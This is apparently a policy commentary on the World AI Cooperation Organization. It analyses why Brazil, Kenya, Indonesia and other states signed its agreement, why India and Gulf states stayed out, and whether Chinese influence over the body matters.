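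BRICS members are split over joining the World AI Cooperation Organization. Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa were among the first signatories, and Iran signed two weeks later. India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates have not signed. Neither has Saudi Arabia, which Brazil counted as a BRICS member in 2025, although the kingdom has been ambiguous about whether it has joined the group.

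### Why Brazil, Kenya and Indonesia may have joined

The simplest explanation is that governments want technology and training. Guo said that WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South. China has pursued capacity building for several years. In 2024 it proposed a General Assembly resolution on the subject for AI, which more than 140 countries co-sponsored, according to 经济日报's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary from the Chinese state press. China followed the resolution with a plan that included ten training programmes for developing countries by the end of 2025.

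If each of the ten courses took 40 officials, China would train 400 people, or about three for every country in the G77. Three more AI specialists would still help a ministry in Nairobi that had only two, particularly if they learned to test models as well as use them. But WAICO would have to offer many more places, or longer courses, to change what most members can do.

Countries can already get some of what they want without joining WAICO. A university in São Paulo can download a Chinese open-weight model, and Senegal obtained its Chinese-financed data centre years before WAICO existed. The desire for access is a stronger explanation for signing if members will receive something extra, such as reserved computing power, but China did not promise this in its announcement of the signing.

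A second possibility is that these governments are hedging, keeping good relations with rival powers to avoid depending on either. Kenya also helped found the Western-led network of AI safety institutes. The United States has designated both Kenya and Brazil as major non-NATO allies, and Indonesia and Brazil belong to BRICS and have applied to join the OECD. Signing is a low-commitment way to hedge, since a government that changes its mind can decline to ratify.

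Hedging can still be risky. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia signed the WAICO agreement in July 2026, and all three came under the new American licence rule for AI chips in November. There is no evidence that WAICO was the reason, and the rule also covers Singapore and Thailand, which are not among the known signatories. But a government worried about American retaliation could reasonably become more cautious about ratifying.

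Finally, the signatories may agree with China about how the world should govern AI. WAICO's agreement refers to "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", a phrase common in Chinese diplomacy. The same words appear in the declaration BRICS leaders adopted in India (*BRICS Declaration 2026*, 2026). Lula's complaints about "tech oligarchs" also fit well with Xi's claim that WAICO answers the call of the Global South.

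Shared views do not fully explain which BRICS members joined. India accepted that formula in September and had endorsed the Rio statement on AI, yet it did not join. India is China's rival in Asia and wants to lead the Global South. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are building huge data centres with American chips, for which they need the US government's permission. The BRICS members that stayed out therefore had more to lose by joining, or less to gain, than Ethiopia or South Africa.

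A mixture of access and hedging seems the most likely explanation for Kenya and Indonesia. Brazil is probably more sympathetic to the ideas, since Lula has promoted similar ones at BRICS, the G7 and the UN. When the governments ratify should make their motives clearer, because a country that mainly wants training has a reason to ratify as soon as courses are on offer, while one that is hedging can leave its signature unratified for years.

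### The dispute over Chinese influence

China proposed WAICO, will host it and is likely to pay for most of it. WAICO could therefore teach officials to use Chinese systems, write technical standards that suit Chinese companies, and avoid subjects that embarrass Beijing, such as surveillance. Several WAICO members jail their critics, so a majority might well want "safe" AI to mean AI that refuses to discuss politics. Once a ministry has trained its staff on one country's models and built its services around them, switching to another supplier becomes expensive.

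China replies that WAICO is open to everyone. The 经济日报 commentary contrasts it with countries that build digital walls and exclusive technology circles, and argues that it gives developing states an institution through which they can take part in AI governance. According to Xinhua, Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said the organisation could become a leading international institution for AI. A founding member can also argue that it already depends on foreign suppliers, most of them American, and that a second source of technology leaves it less exposed to either source.

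Open membership would keep WAICO from being an exclusive club, but China could still control it if it pays the staff. The argument that WAICO would give members a second supplier is stronger, provided that they keep buying from both. A government that used WAICO's training to replace all its American systems with Chinese ones would still depend on a single country.

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank offers some evidence for both sides. Britain, Germany and many other democracies joined it, and it has financed projects jointly with the World Bank. In 2023 its Canadian head of communications resigned, saying that Communist Party members dominated the bank. The bank denied this, but Canada froze its ties. India is the bank's second-largest shareholder, despite often hostile relations with China, so a general refusal to join Chinese-led organisations is unlikely to explain its absence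 from WAICO. India helped to negotiate the bank's rules, which gave it a substantial vote.

Through WAICO, China could also use its legal power over its frontier developers to require them to let testers from Kenya, Brazil and Indonesia examine new models in Swahili, Portuguese and Indonesian before release. No other forum in the Global South can arrange this. The tests would give importing countries evidence they cannot easily get elsewhere, and would be good publicity for any Chinese model that did well. Testers would need the right to publish bad results too, or the arrangement would serve as advertising. The tests would not cover American models, because WAICO has no authority over their developers.

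The announced goals do not include such access. Signatories could ask for it before they ratify, along with a limit on China's share of the budget and a say in who runs the secretariat. They probably have more bargaining power now than they will later, because an organisation meant to be global needs more than one ratification.
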